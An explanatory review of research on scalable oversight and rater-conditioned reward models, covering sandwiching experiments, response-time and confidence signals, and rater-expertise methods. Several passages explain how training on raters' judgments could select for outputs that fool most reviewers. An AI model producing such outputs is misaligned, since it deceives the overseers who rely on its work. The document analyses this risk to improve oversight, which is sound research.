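GPQA, a benchmark by Rein and others, contains 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be difficult to answer by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the original human results. Highly skilled people from outside the relevant field averaged more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access and got 34% right, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting questions that the experts later identified as flawed.

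GPQA was designed to have questions that outsiders would fail, so this gap overstates how much a doctorate usually helps. GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that AI developers often use, exaggerates the gap further because it keeps only questions that both experts answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. But the result for the full set still shows that half an hour, general ability and a search engine can be a very poor substitute for knowing the subject.

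Suppose the outsiders were guessing after 1 minute, reached 34% after 30, and kept improving linearly with the logarithm of time. They would need about seven years without a break to reach the experts' 65%. The linear trend is only an assumption, but seven years is roughly how long it takes to become an expert, and the outsiders may have to become experts to reach 65%. For the company, this means that changing the time field from 30 minutes to 600 may do little for patches that need specialist knowledge. To predict what a specialist would find, the company would need reviews by specialists.

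### Help from an unreliable assistant

An AI assistant can supply missing knowledge faster than a search engine, but the person then has to decide when to believe it. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using an assistant that is weak by current standards. Their experiment simplified a design called sandwiching, so named because the AI system's ability lies between that of the non-experts who use it and that of the experts who check the result. They used an answer key in place of the experts.

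One task used exam questions from many subjects. The other used questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only 5 minutes per question. The results for each task come from four people, who each answered 100 questions with the assistant and 100 without.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no help | 57.2% | 48.6% |
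| Four people voting, no help | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people voting, each with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

For the stories, the expert estimate comes from groups of people who could read without a time limit. When group votes are compared with group votes, the assistant closed about 83% of the gap between readers with 5 minutes and readers with unlimited time. Participants checked its answers by asking for quotations and searching for them in the story, which they already had. On the exam questions, which required outside knowledge, the assistant closed half of the gap to the estimate for a committee of experts.

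Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which helped them learn when to trust the assistant. Someone reviewing a new AI system's work wouldn't have that help. Participants also became overconfident with the assistant on the exam questions. When the vote reached 99% confidence, the highest possible, it was right only 81% of the time. All four participants had consulted the same assistant, so voting couldn't remove a mistake that had persuaded all of them.

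Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of two tasks and excluded the best performer on each, because both scored higher without help than the assistant did. One answered 84% of the exam questions correctly. The other answered 89% of the story questions correctly in 5 minutes each, apparently because they were an unusually fast reader, although the researchers couldn't fully rule out cheating. Excluding them made sense in a study of people who need help, but it removed the people whose judgments a developer would most want to learn from.

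The sandwich design is still in use. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who want an AI system to build software but can't fully specify what they want or check the result. These people are like a manager at the company who has to approve a patch but can't read code.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) give a less encouraging explanation of the 2022 results. They reanalyzed the exam data and found that people with the assistant were less likely to be right if the conversation lasted more than one turn. People may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answer on the rest. This strategy can do better than either the person or the assistant alone, but its advantage disappears once the assistant knows everything the person does. But the finding about long conversations is weaker evidence than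 it seems, because people probably had longer conversations about harder questions. The company's logs had the same problem with slow reviews.

For their own first study, Recchia and colleagues chose questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few people would know the answers. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, and the assistant's direct answer was correct on exactly three of them. Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the assistant and 71% afterward. They would have done better by accepting its answer every time, which would have scored 75%. Half the participants first read the assistant's arguments for both options. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis those participants did better on the questions where the assistant's direct answer was wrong.

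The study also included a small attempt to reproduce a good overseer. For each participant, the researchers gave the AI model that person's conversation, told it to imitate their way of asking questions, and tested it on 72 new questions on which it normally scored 75%. The best conversation raised the score to 84.9%, just short of the ten-point improvement that would have earned its author a bonus. That result may be partly luck, since it was the best of 192 attempts, and Recchia and colleagues think the conversation's length mainly gave the model more steps in which to correct itself. Because the model was imitating real participants, even a larger improvement wouldn't have shown that it could imitate an overseer who was better than all of them.

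Their second study gave people more time and a search engine. Each of 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions. For each question, they saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was correct three-quarters of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when those answers were wrong. Half of them also received a list of research suggestions from GPT-4, but the list gave no overall advantage, even though experts had judged that for every wrong answer, at least one suggestion would probably lead a non-expert in the right direction.

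This is a serious problem for the proposal because the freelancers were judging an AI system's answers, much as raters do. On the wrong answers, their research seems to have strengthened the shared bias b. A model that learned from their judgments before and after 20 minutes of research, then extrapolated to 10 hours, could predict even greater confidence in the same mistakes. Research also made people more confident in the three-quarters of answers that were right, so the result doesn't mean it made them less accurate overall. But a developer trains against the predicted score, and that training would select for the wrong answers that people still accept after research.

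### Trading time, tools and expertise

These experiments suggest that time, tools and expertise can replace one another only for some kinds of work. A fast reader needs less time with a story, and an assistant that finds quotations can make up for slow reading. In both cases, the answer is in the text and the person would recognize it when they found it. Someone who doesn't know any chemistry may not recognize the right answer even with the relevant page open, so more time and better search help much less.

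An AI assistant can replace expertise when the person can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Recchia and colleagues summarize a review by Vaccaro and others (2024) of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, though the experiments from 2022 and 2023 didn't show this overall loss. The combination typically did better than either alone where people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was more accurate. Developers would most like help with supervision where the AI is more accurate, but adding "has an AI assistant" to the predicted rater's attributes may not improve the judgment there.

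So a model of raters shouldn't assume that each attribute has its own separate effect. For novices with 100 hours, GPQA and the Nairobi experiment make the lowest of the three earlier estimates, no improvement at all, more plausible for specialist work. A formula that allows for this is

log-odds of being right = α + τ · ln t + κ · e + γ · e · ln t

Here t is time and e is 0 for a novice and 1 for an expert. The effect of time on a novice is τ, and its effect on an expert is τ + γ. If γ is zero, the model reduces to the earlier one with separate effects. If τ is zero and γ is positive, extra time helps only experts.

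To estimate γ, the company needs to assign both novices and specialists to two or more time limits, which none of these experiments did. It could have novices and specialists review patches for 10 or 60 minutes, with or without an AI assistant, which makes eight groups. With 100 reviews in each group, this would take about 470 hours, half of them specialists' time. If reviewers are right around 70% of the time, the company could detect a gap of about 13 percentage points between how much extra time improves specialists' accuracy and how much it improves novices'. Detecting a gap half that size would take four times as many reviews.

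## What recorded response times and confidence reveal

Recording how long each ordinary review takes and how sure the reviewer feels would cost the company almost nothing, unlike the eight-group experiment. Such records are hard to interpret because a review can take a long time either because the reviewer is careful or because the patch is confusing.

### Evidence that accumulates to a bound

The drift-diffusion model, an account of quick choices, separates these two causes. When a reviewer chooses between patches A and B, the model assumes they keep a running total of the evidence, starting at zero. The total moves toward one patch at an average rate v, the drift, while random noise pushes it up and down. The reviewer chooses A when the total reaches an upper bound, k, and B when it reaches −k. The drift is large when the evidence clearly favors one patch, and the bound is high when the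 reviewer wants a lot of evidence before deciding.

If A is better, v is positive, and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the reviewer's accuracy and average decision time are

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2kv))

E[T] = (k/v) · tanh(kv)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to its input for small inputs and levels off at 1 for large ones. The units of time are arbitrary.

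| Bound k | Drift v | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 3.80 |

When v falls from 1 to 0.2, the patches become harder to tell apart, so the reviewer takes 30% longer and is right much less often. If k then doubles, the reviewer is more careful with equally hard patches, taking almost four times as long and choosing correctly more often. A longer time can therefore reflect either a harder choice or a more careful reviewer. In a log that mixes all three cases, the careful reviewer with hard patches takes five times as long as the hasty reviewer with easy ones and is 19 percentage points less accurate.

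Both patterns appeared in an experiment by Forst and Glöckner (2026), *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*. Each of 128 participants made 60 choices between two stocks, using predictions from four experts whose past accuracy they could see. The experimenters randomly told people either to decide quickly and intuitively or to take their time. Those told to take their time averaged 9.2 seconds per choice, compared with 5.6 for the others, and picked the stock with the better odds 91% of the time, compared with 87%. But across the 60 tasks, people tended to feel less sure about the ones that took longer, with a correlation of −0.71 between average time and average confidence.

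### What a model learns from logged time

For a given pair of patches and a given bound, right and wrong choices take equally long on average. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this known property of the model to estimate preferences. It also limits what the company can get by entering a long time. A reward model that had learned the logs perfectly would predict, for a pair x and a logged time t,

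P(correct | x, t) = Σₖ σ(2k · v(x)) · P(k | x, t)

This prediction is an average of the accuracies of the reviewers in the data, weighted by how likely each kind of reviewer is to have taken that long. Suppose half the reviewers have k = 1, half have k = 2, and v is 0.2. As the company enters longer times, the prediction rises from 60% toward 69%, because the reviewer is more likely to have been a cautious one, but it never exceeds 69%. A reviewer with k = 10 would be right 98% of the time and would take about 49 times as long as one with k = 1, but the logs contain no such reviewer.

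That is the favorable case, where the model can infer difficulty from the patches. If it can't, the prediction may fall instead, as in the earlier logs of easy and hard patches.

The company would do better to estimate each reviewer's bound and then request a higher one. It can score each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1. The average choice divided by the average time then equals v/k, and the log-odds of choosing A equal 2kv, so dividing the log-odds by that ratio gives 2k². In the last row of the table, the ratio is 0.38/3.80, or 0.1, and the log-odds are 0.8. Dividing 0.8 by 0.1 gives 8, so k is 2. From verdicts alone, the company could estimate only the product of k and v. If it also records times, it can distinguish a cautious reviewer with weak evidence from a hasty one with strong evidence.

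Times can't reveal a shared bias, though. In the earlier formula with β and b, β corresponds to 2k, and v to Δr + b, the true difference in quality plus the bias. Suppose a bias toward tidy comments changes v from 0.2 to −0.2. As in the earlier table, greater reliability then makes a reviewer worse, and one with k = 10 is right only 2% of the time. The logs would not show this, because the formula for time gives the same result for v and −v.

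In the drift-diffusion model, as in the earlier reward model that only multiplies the score by β(a), longer thought cannot change which patch most reviewers prefer. This may be reasonable for choices that take a few seconds, but over ten hours a reviewer opens new files and runs new tests, which can change v. Even in quick choices, people seem to reinterpret the evidence as they go rather than just adding it up. Forst and Glöckner argue that a network model, in which people adjust their view of the evidence until it fits together, explains their results more directly than a rising bound.

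### Reading a fast choice as a strong preference

Most research that uses response times to learn preferences instead treats the time as a measure of how strongly someone prefers one option. It assumes the bound is roughly the same for everyone, or adjusts for it.

People also use response times to infer how strongly others prefer one option to another. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences based on response times*, give the example of a friend who immediately chooses a movie over hiking but hesitates before choosing a movie over a museum. Her choices don't reveal whether she prefers hiking or the museum, but her hesitation suggests she prefers the museum. The researchers ran the drift-diffusion model in reverse, using Bayes' rule to work out which preferences would best explain a given choice and response time. As their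 model predicted, participants inferred a stronger preference from a faster choice and used response times to predict choices they hadn't seen. They also took into account whether the person was being cautious or careless, since a quick decision is much stronger evidence of a preference when the person is cautious. The experiments tested how people reason about others' choices, not how often their inferences are correct.

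Response times are most useful when the choices themselves are nearly unanimous. With k = 1, someone chooses the better option 98% of the time if v is 2, and more than 99% of the time if v is 3. With choices alone, it would take many comparisons to tell these two preferences apart, but the average response time falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33.

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used response times in a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly decides what to try next and learns from the result. Theirs shows a person pairs of options to identify the person's favorite within a time budget. They give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips contain little information, but a customer who takes longer to skip a product may dislike it less. To test the algorithm, they fitted the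 drift-diffusion model to participants in three existing datasets of real choices and times, then simulated the participants' answers. In all three, using times made the algorithm less likely to pick the wrong option. In a separate test on synthetic data, times helped most when preferences were strong, and helped little but did no harm when preferences were weak.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the approach to neural-network reward models and to comparisons that no algorithm had selected. With k = 1, the difference in reward between two options equals the average choice divided by the average time. Fitting that relationship directly is fragile, because any error in the estimated time goes straight into the reward. So they first make rough estimates of the reward difference, r̂(x), and the expected time, t̂(x), then train the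 final model r to minimize the average of

(Y − (T − t̂(x)) · r̂(x) − r(x) · t̂(x))²

where Y is the choice (+1 or −1) and T is the recorded time. If t̂ is too high by some amount δ, one part of the expression changes by +δr̂ and another by −δr. These nearly cancel when the rough estimate is close to the final one, so a small error in the expected time does little damage.

In one test, they trained on 2,000 simulated comparisons and varied the bound without giving the method its value. Compared with ordinary training on choices, the new method reduced the squared error in the learned rewards by 29% at the lowest bound and 50% at the highest. The loss from picking worse options fell by only 15% and 18%, since a model's estimate of how much better an option is can be wrong and still lead to the right pick. The researchers also tested the method on a large public collection of AI-generated images,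 but again simulated the choices and times. All the simulated raters followed the drift-diffusion model and had the same preferences, so these gains show what response times could add if people behaved as the method assumes.

Text creates a further problem because the recorded time includes reading. Sawarni and colleagues note that reading time may depend on the text itself. At 240 words a minute, a rater needs more than three minutes to read two 400-word answers. If the decision then takes about ten seconds, small differences in reading speed could easily obscure differences in decision time.

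### When raters want different things

A method for real raters also has to allow for differences in what they want. Suppose 70% of raters slightly prefer answer A, with v = 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer B, with v = −2. If everyone's bound is 1, about 52% of the recorded choices favor A. An ordinary reward model trained on these choices would rank A higher, even though the average v is −0.25, which favors B. Response times contain the missing information about preference strength, because raters who strongly prefer B decide in about half the time of the others.

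Echenique and colleagues prove that anonymous choices and response times are enough to recover the average preference, even if each person makes only one choice. Their method first estimates the common bound, mainly from how rare very fast choices are, since a higher bound takes longer to reach. It then converts each choice and time into an estimate of v and averages the estimates. In simulations, and on a dataset of real choices between money now and money later, the method did as well as a version that was given the bound. A method that used only choices stopped improving before it reached the true average, however much data it had.

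This depends on everyone having the same bound. If k is 1, the average time can't exceed 1, even for someone with no preference. The careful reviewer in the table averages 3.80, so a method that assumed k = 1 would conclude that they have almost no preference between the patches.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) considers people whose preferences don't occur in the training data, which is closer to the company's request. It presents a proof that a model can't always adapt to such people from a handful of choices, and argues that adding response times solves this problem. But the new people differ in what they like rather than in how well they judge, and they all have the same fixed bound, so the result doesn't help predict a more careful reviewer.

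*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) compares response times only within groups, such as the choices of a single rater, so it doesn't have to assume that all raters work at the same speed. If Alice takes 2 minutes on one pair and 6 on another, while Bob takes 10 and 20, the method treats Alice's 2-minute choice as her stronger preference and Bob's 10-minute choice as his. In simulations where raters worked at different speeds, the method needed only 61–83% as much data to match an ordinary reward model. The paper's experiment with language models used agreement among raters instead of response times, so it doesn't show that response times help with language models.

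Ranking within each rater is a sensible way to measure the strength of preferences, but it discards the difference between Alice and Bob, which the company needs to predict a more careful reviewer. If one reviewer approves the login patch after 2 minutes and another rejects it after 30, a method that treats speed as a sign of strength would count the approval as the stronger preference, while the proposal would give more weight to the rejection. For a question of taste, such as which of two short stories someone enjoys, the quick choice may well deserve more weight. But when a flaw takes 20 minutes to find, giving the quick choice more weight would make the reward model worse.

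### Noise in the logs

None of these methods has been tested directly on timed human judgments of language-model answers. Echenique and colleagues say that the standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times. The data may often exist anyway, since *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that response times can be recovered from time stamps even in experiments that weren't designed to study them. But a time stamp doesn't show whether the rater was working or had left the page open overnight.

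*JudgmentBench* shows how much this can matter, even with professional raters. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the dataset by having 51 lawyers evaluate AI-written legal work on 30 tasks. For each task, a lawyer either compared pairs of documents or scored each document against a rubric, a list of criteria worth points. The instructions encouraged the lawyers to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation. Of the 3,069 recorded times, 56 were over 30 minutes, and the longest was 3,244 minutes, or about 54 hours.

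The researchers kept those 56 judgments but left their times out of the 242-hour total. Including them would have added at least 82 hours, a third more, from less than 2% of the records. Leaving them out makes sense for estimating what the work cost, but the company would lose the longest reviews, which it most wants to learn from. Nobody reads a document for 54 hours without stopping, but a lawyer might well spend 35 minutes on a difficult one, and the recorded time alone doesn't distinguish a long review from an abandoned page. Capping long times, which Sawarni and colleagues suggest for a technical reason, reduces the distortion but still counts an abandoned page as a long review. Eye tracking, which Li and colleagues suggest for filtering out unreliable responses, would be much more expensive than recording times.

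Response time also depended on the format. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, while the median rubric score took 4.73 minutes. Yet comparisons favored the better document 67% of the time, and rubric scores only 54%. A reward model trained on both formats without a record of which format each judgment used could learn that slower judgments are worse.

These percentages need some caution because the researchers created the quality differences by asking Claude Opus 4.6 for excellent, good or intermediate work, and the better documents tended to be longer. They regenerated some of the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones, and estimated that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance in the comparisons was associated with length. For this estimate, they assumed that being longer helps a good document as much as being shorter hurts it. The lawyers may therefore have been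 quick partly because they relied on length, though length may have been a fair guide, since careful legal work often has to cover more exceptions.

The median time of about two minutes is itself a problem for the proposal, because such a log would contain few examples of long, careful comparison even with no abandoned pages. The lawyers had a median of ten years' experience, and they typically used a tenth of the suggested time.

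### What confidence tracks

Confidence ratings aren't distorted when a rater leaves the page, as response times are, but a rater can be confident and wrong. The psychologist Asher Koriat found that people tend to be more confident when they choose the most common answer, whether or not it is right, so on a question that misleads most people, those who choose the popular wrong answer are usually more confident than those who choose the right one. This is consistent with Recchia and colleagues' second study, in which freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as they researched them.

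Filtering by confidence can therefore make a shared bias worse. In the earlier example of two proofs, 70 of 100 raters prefer the fluent but invalid one. Suppose half of those 70 say they are very confident, but only a third of the other 30 do. If the company keeps only the very confident judgments, it has 35 for the invalid proof and 10 for the valid one, so support for the invalid proof rises from 70% to 78%.

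The same filter can raise overall accuracy when the majority of raters is usually right. If the majority is right on four questions in five, raters split 70 to 30 on every question, and confidence follows the majority as before, the filter raises the overall share of correct judgments from 62% to 67%. But on the misleading questions, where the majority is wrong, it lowers that share from 30% to 22%. A developer who checked only the overall figure would conclude that the filter had improved the data. The reward model would then give even higher scores to outputs that fool most people.

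Confidence is still useful as a measure of how clear the evidence seems. In Forst and Glöckner's experiment, people were more confident when the more accurate experts clearly favored one stock. The correlation between a person's confidence and this difference in support averaged 0.30 for those told to decide intuitively and 0.41 for those told to take their time, so deliberation seems to have made the ratings more informative. But deliberation made people more accurate without making them more confident overall, so confidence would have been a poor way to identify the more careful group.

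The company could use low confidence to decide which patches need a longer review or a specialist. It would also need to do the same for a random sample of confidently approved patches, because a flaw that reviewers miss doesn't lower their confidence. Those reviews would show how often confident reviewers are wrong, at least about flaws that a longer review can find.

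## Reward models conditioned on the rater

Response times and confidence ratings describe single judgments. Most published models that take the rater as an input use longer-lasting facts about the rater, such as who they are, what they like or how often they are right. These models often predict people's judgments much better than a pooled model, which ignores who made each judgment. Nobody seems to have used one to predict the judgments of a rater more careful or skilled than any in its training data.

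### A jury drawn from the raters

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) worked on detecting toxic comments online, a task on which people often disagree. They used an existing public dataset in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five people rating each comment.

The model receives the text of a comment, an ID number for the rater, and the groups the rater reported belonging to, such as gender, race, age, education and political affiliation. It represents each of these as a list of numbers. The list for the ID number starts out random, and training adjusts it to capture how that rater differs from others in the same groups. A neural network then combines the lists to predict the rater's rating.

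To use the model, a developer describes a jury, such as one with six women and six men. The system draws raters who fit the description, predicts each one's rating and averages the twelve predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result. The company with the code patches could fill its jury with its best security reviewers and get their predicted verdict on every patch without paying them to read it.

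Gordon and colleagues tested the model on comments it had not seen.

| What the model knew about the rater | Average error on the 0–4 scale |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 |
| Groups | 0.81 |
| Groups and identity | 0.61 |

Less than a third of the improvement came from knowing the rater's group, and the rest came from knowing the individual. This complicates the proposal, because the company can enter a longer time or a higher exam score, but it can't raise a rater's identity in the same way. Facts about how someone made a judgment might be more informative than group membership, but this experiment didn't include them.

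The model also predicted average ratings better than the pooled model did, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41 on 550 comments that ten people had rated. In a separate study, content moderators chose their own juries, whose verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments. So the choice of overseer can matter a good deal even when every juror comes from the existing data.

Gordon and colleagues also guarded against extrapolation. If a group has too few raters to fill the requested seats, the interface blocks the request and prompts the developer to collect more data. Taking the median of many juries limits the error when the model mispredicts a few jurors, but it helps less when the model mispredicts most of them. That could happen with a jury of twelve simulated 10-hour reviewers, since all twelve verdicts would depend on the same extrapolation.

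### Taste from a few comparisons

Jury learning can't capture what is distinctive about a rater until it has trained on that person's ratings. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) developed a model that adapts to a person from a few comparisons, without further training (*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*).

One part of the model, the encoder, reads the person's comparisons and produces a probability distribution over z, a list of numbers that summarizes their preferences. This distribution can reflect how much uncertainty about the person remains. The other part takes an output and a value of z drawn from the distribution and computes the score r(x, y, z). Training adjusts both parts so that the scores predict the person's other choices. It also penalizes large differences between the encoder's distribution and a fixed starting distribution,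 which makes z less likely to encode accidental details of the sample.

According to Poddar and colleagues, realistic preference data from diverse users didn't yet exist at scale in 2024, so they simulated the users. They started from UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI-written answers with separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. In one test, one simulated user always preferred the more helpful answer and the other preferred the more honest one. The researchers kept only the pairs of answers on which the two users disagreed, so a pooled model could do no better than chance. It predicted 49.84% of the choices correctly, compared with 74.75% for their method. With four simulated users, who sometimes agreed, the pooled model predicted 53.48% correctly and their method 61.49%.

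The method still beat the pooled model when the researchers reversed a quarter of the choices that the encoder read. When they reversed half, the sample contained no information about the user, and the two models performed equally well.

Poddar and colleagues also found that scores for different values of z could have very different scales, because comparisons don't determine the scale. They got better results in some simulated robotics tasks when they scored each outcome by the average probability, always between 0 and 1, that the person would prefer it to other outcomes in the data. The company could do the same with its 600-minute score, so that a patch with an extremely high prediction would gain little over one with a very high prediction. This wouldn't correct the ranking of the patches if the prediction was wrong.

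### How reward features work

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses a simpler method that requires ordinary comparisons and a label for who made each one.

First, a shared network computes d numbers for each output y to prompt x. These are the reward features, written φ(x, y). Each rater h has d weights, wₕ, and the rater's score for an output is the weighted sum of its features:

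rₕ(x, y) = wₕ · φ(x, y)

With this score, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x, h) = σ(wₕ · [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)])

Next, training adjusts the shared network and each rater's weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer doesn't specify what the features mean, and the raters don't have to explain their choices. To add a new rater, the developer freezes the network and fits only a new set of weights to a few of that person's comparisons. This is logistic regression, which computers solve quickly and reliably. The developer can use the new weights to score candidate answers for that person and choose among them.

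For example, suppose one feature measures a patch's safety and another its tidiness. Patch A scores one point higher than patch B on safety and one point lower on tidiness.

| Reviewer | Weight on safety | Weight on tidiness | Difference in score (A − B) | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| Carol | 3 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Bob | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 27% |

Carol's weights are twice Alice's, so she has the same preferences but follows them more consistently, as if her reliability parameter β were doubled. Bob weighs the features differently and prefers the other patch. His weights would be the same whether he cares more about tidy code or is mistaken about what makes a patch good.

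Barreto and colleagues tested the method with 120 simulated raters, whose choices depended on four UltraFeedback scores, and then adapted it to three new simulated users. When most raters cared mainly about one quality, adaptation helped little with two of the new users, because they tended to agree with the majority. It clearly helped with the third, who liked helpful and truthful answers but disliked answers that followed instructions, a rare combination among the training raters. The researchers then replaced the raters with ones whose preferences came in opposing pairs. The pooled model now did no better than chance, while the reward features did about as well as before.

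Another test used simpler features, such as an answer's length and its number of adjectives, and had each model pick the best of 40 answers. After 30 comparisons from one of the new users, the reward-feature model's pick was better for that user 66% of the time than the pooled model's pick, ignoring ties. A further experiment used eight public reward models as raters, holding out each in turn. With enough comparisons, the method matched or beat the pooled model on all eight. People's preferences had shaped those reward models, but no individual person judged anything in these experiments. On raters included in its training, the method was about as accurate as variational preference learning (61.61% compared with 61.49%).

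The third new user shows that a model can learn preferences that are rare in its training data. But the model needed that user's own comparisons to do so, and the user differed from the others in taste, not skill. The simulated raters in both projects calculated their preferences without error, so the models had no differences in skill to learn.

### Could the weights represent a 10-hour reviewer?

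If the company did obtain thirty comparisons from 10-hour reviews, it could freeze its features and fit new weights on them to the comparisons. The reviews would take 300 hours. Real reviewers sometimes contradict themselves, so their thirty comparisons would contain less information than thirty from a simulated user. The weights can also only recombine features the network has already learned, not add new ones. If no reviewer's choice ever depended on whether session numbers were predictable, nothing in training rewarded learning a feature for it.

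Without any 10-hour comparisons, the company could fit separate weights for each time limit and extend the trend to 10 hours. Suppose the weight on tidiness is 0.8 at 2 minutes, 0.5 at 10 and 0.3 at 30. These values lie close to a straight line in the logarithm of time, and extending that line gives a weight of about −0.25 at 600 minutes. The predicted 10-hour reviewer would then prefer untidy code. The weight may instead shrink toward zero without becoming negative as reviewers take more care, but the company would have to impose that limit itself.

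A related design avoids this failure by ruling out extrapolation. Barreto and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Chen and others that represents each person as a weighted average of a few typical people. Everyone must then fall within the convex hull of those typical people, so the method can't represent someone with more extreme preferences. By the same logic, it couldn't represent a reviewer better than all of them.

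The published design closest to the company's request may be another 2024 method, by Li and others, that Barreto and colleagues also describe. It represents a user by an identification number and, optionally, a text description. For a new user, it uses a generic identity plus any text description. The company could enter "security specialist, 10 hours, all tools" without having any judgments from such a person. However, the method aims to personalize a language model's answers, and Barreto and colleagues' description doesn't mention a test of whether it can predict more skilled judgment.

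### Choosing the most reliable rater

Personalization makes sense when each person should get the answer they prefer. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a pooled model can please at most 51%, while a model conditioned on who is asking could please nearly everyone. But the verdict on a patch that leaks passwords shouldn't depend on who reviews it, and in such cases it is better to estimate who is most likely to be right.

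*The Expertise Problem* lets the reliability parameter depend on both the rater and the comparison. Four simulated raters, each competent in a different region, compared clips of a simulated robot. The learning algorithm used their choices to train the robot either to balance a pole on a cart or to walk.

| Who judged each comparison | Pole-balancing reward | Walking reward |
|---|---|---|
| A rater chosen at random | 396 | 259 |
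| The most reliable rater for that comparison | 756 | 890 |

These are averages of five runs, and the pole-balancing results varied so much between runs that the gain there is uncertain. The algorithm also had access to each rater's true reliability, which the paper acknowledges would not be possible with people. The paper suggests estimating reliability from how a person answers similar questions, or training a second network to predict it. All four raters followed the same underlying score with different amounts of noise, so the experiment didn't include a shared bias. In this setting, choosing a good rater mainly reduces the number of comparisons needed, because enough comparisons from a noisy rater would eventually give the same ranking.

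Some comparisons had no reliable rater because the two clips came from different specialists' regions. The company would face the same problem if it asked whether a login patch is better than a page-layout patch. Choosing pairs of similar clips raised the average walking reward from 890 to 950 but lowered the pole-balancing reward from 756 to 580, possibly because many similar pairs contained little information. A method that looked for pairs both similar and informative scored 939 on walking and 794 on pole-balancing.

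*REALM* doesn't need the raters' reliability in advance. It assumes that the probability of rater i giving label y is

ηᵢ · P(y) + (1 − ηᵢ) / K

where P(y) is the model's own probability for the label, K is the number of options, and ηᵢ is the rater's expertise number. With two options, this is the earlier formula for inattentive raters. Training adjusts the model and the expertise numbers together. If a rater's labels often conflict with what the model predicts, a lower η makes those labels less surprising and reduces their influence on the model.

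The method helped with real raters. On WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments that people labeled as personal attacks or not, the researchers kept the 150 workers who agreed most with the correct labels and the 150 who agreed least. With one label per comment, the middle-sized of three models tested reached 92.4% accuracy using the method, compared with 84.7% using ordinary training. Keeping only the best and worst workers probably made the gain larger than it would be in an ordinary pool. On another dataset, where all the raters were trained and similarly reliable, the method made almost no difference.

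### When most raters are wrong

The paper's most surprising result comes from simulated raters on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics. One rater was right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%, which is much worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, although the paper calls those two "near-random". The largest model reached 26% accuracy with ordinary training on the raters' labels and 76% with *REALM*, nearly as high as the 78% from training on correct labels.

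The labels alone can't explain how the method appears to have overcome an error that most raters shared, because the reversed answers get a lower penalty under the training objective. A model that is certain of the correct answers can fit one rater's labels well but has to treat the other two raters as guessing, for an average penalty of 0.57 per label. Being certain of the reversed answers lowers the penalty to 0.45, because the model can then fit two raters' labels well and has to treat only one rater as guessing.

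Most likely, the language model already had some knowledge of everyday physics, so its predictions matched the good rater's labels before training on the other two raters could distort them. The results for different learning rates support this. The middle-sized model's accuracy on PIQA was only about 40% when the expertise numbers adjusted slowly, but 66% when they adjusted quickly. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the model learning the bad labels before it could discount them.

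That is encouraging for the company, because a language model may detect some flaws that most reviewers miss, and could use them to identify which reviewers to trust. But this works only where the model initially favors the right answer. If neither the model nor most of the reviewers detect the library bug, the method will probably favor the majority's judgment.

### Estimating expertise from pairwise choices

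PIQA questions have two options, as pairwise preferences do, so the method's poor estimates on PIQA are relevant to reward models. The method estimated the reliable rater's η at between 0.28 and 0.44, depending on the other raters. The correct value was 0.8, not 0.9, because a rater who guesses on the remaining 20% of questions still gets half of those right.

Low expertise and an uncertain model can produce the same labels. The formula predicts that the rater will choose the correct answer 63% of the time if η is 0.8 and the model gives that answer a probability of 66%, or if η is 0.28 and the model gives it 96%. In a reward model, a low η with large score differences would similarly be hard to distinguish from a high η with small ones. The company therefore shouldn't interpret an η of 0.28, or a request for 0.9, as a particular level of accuracy.

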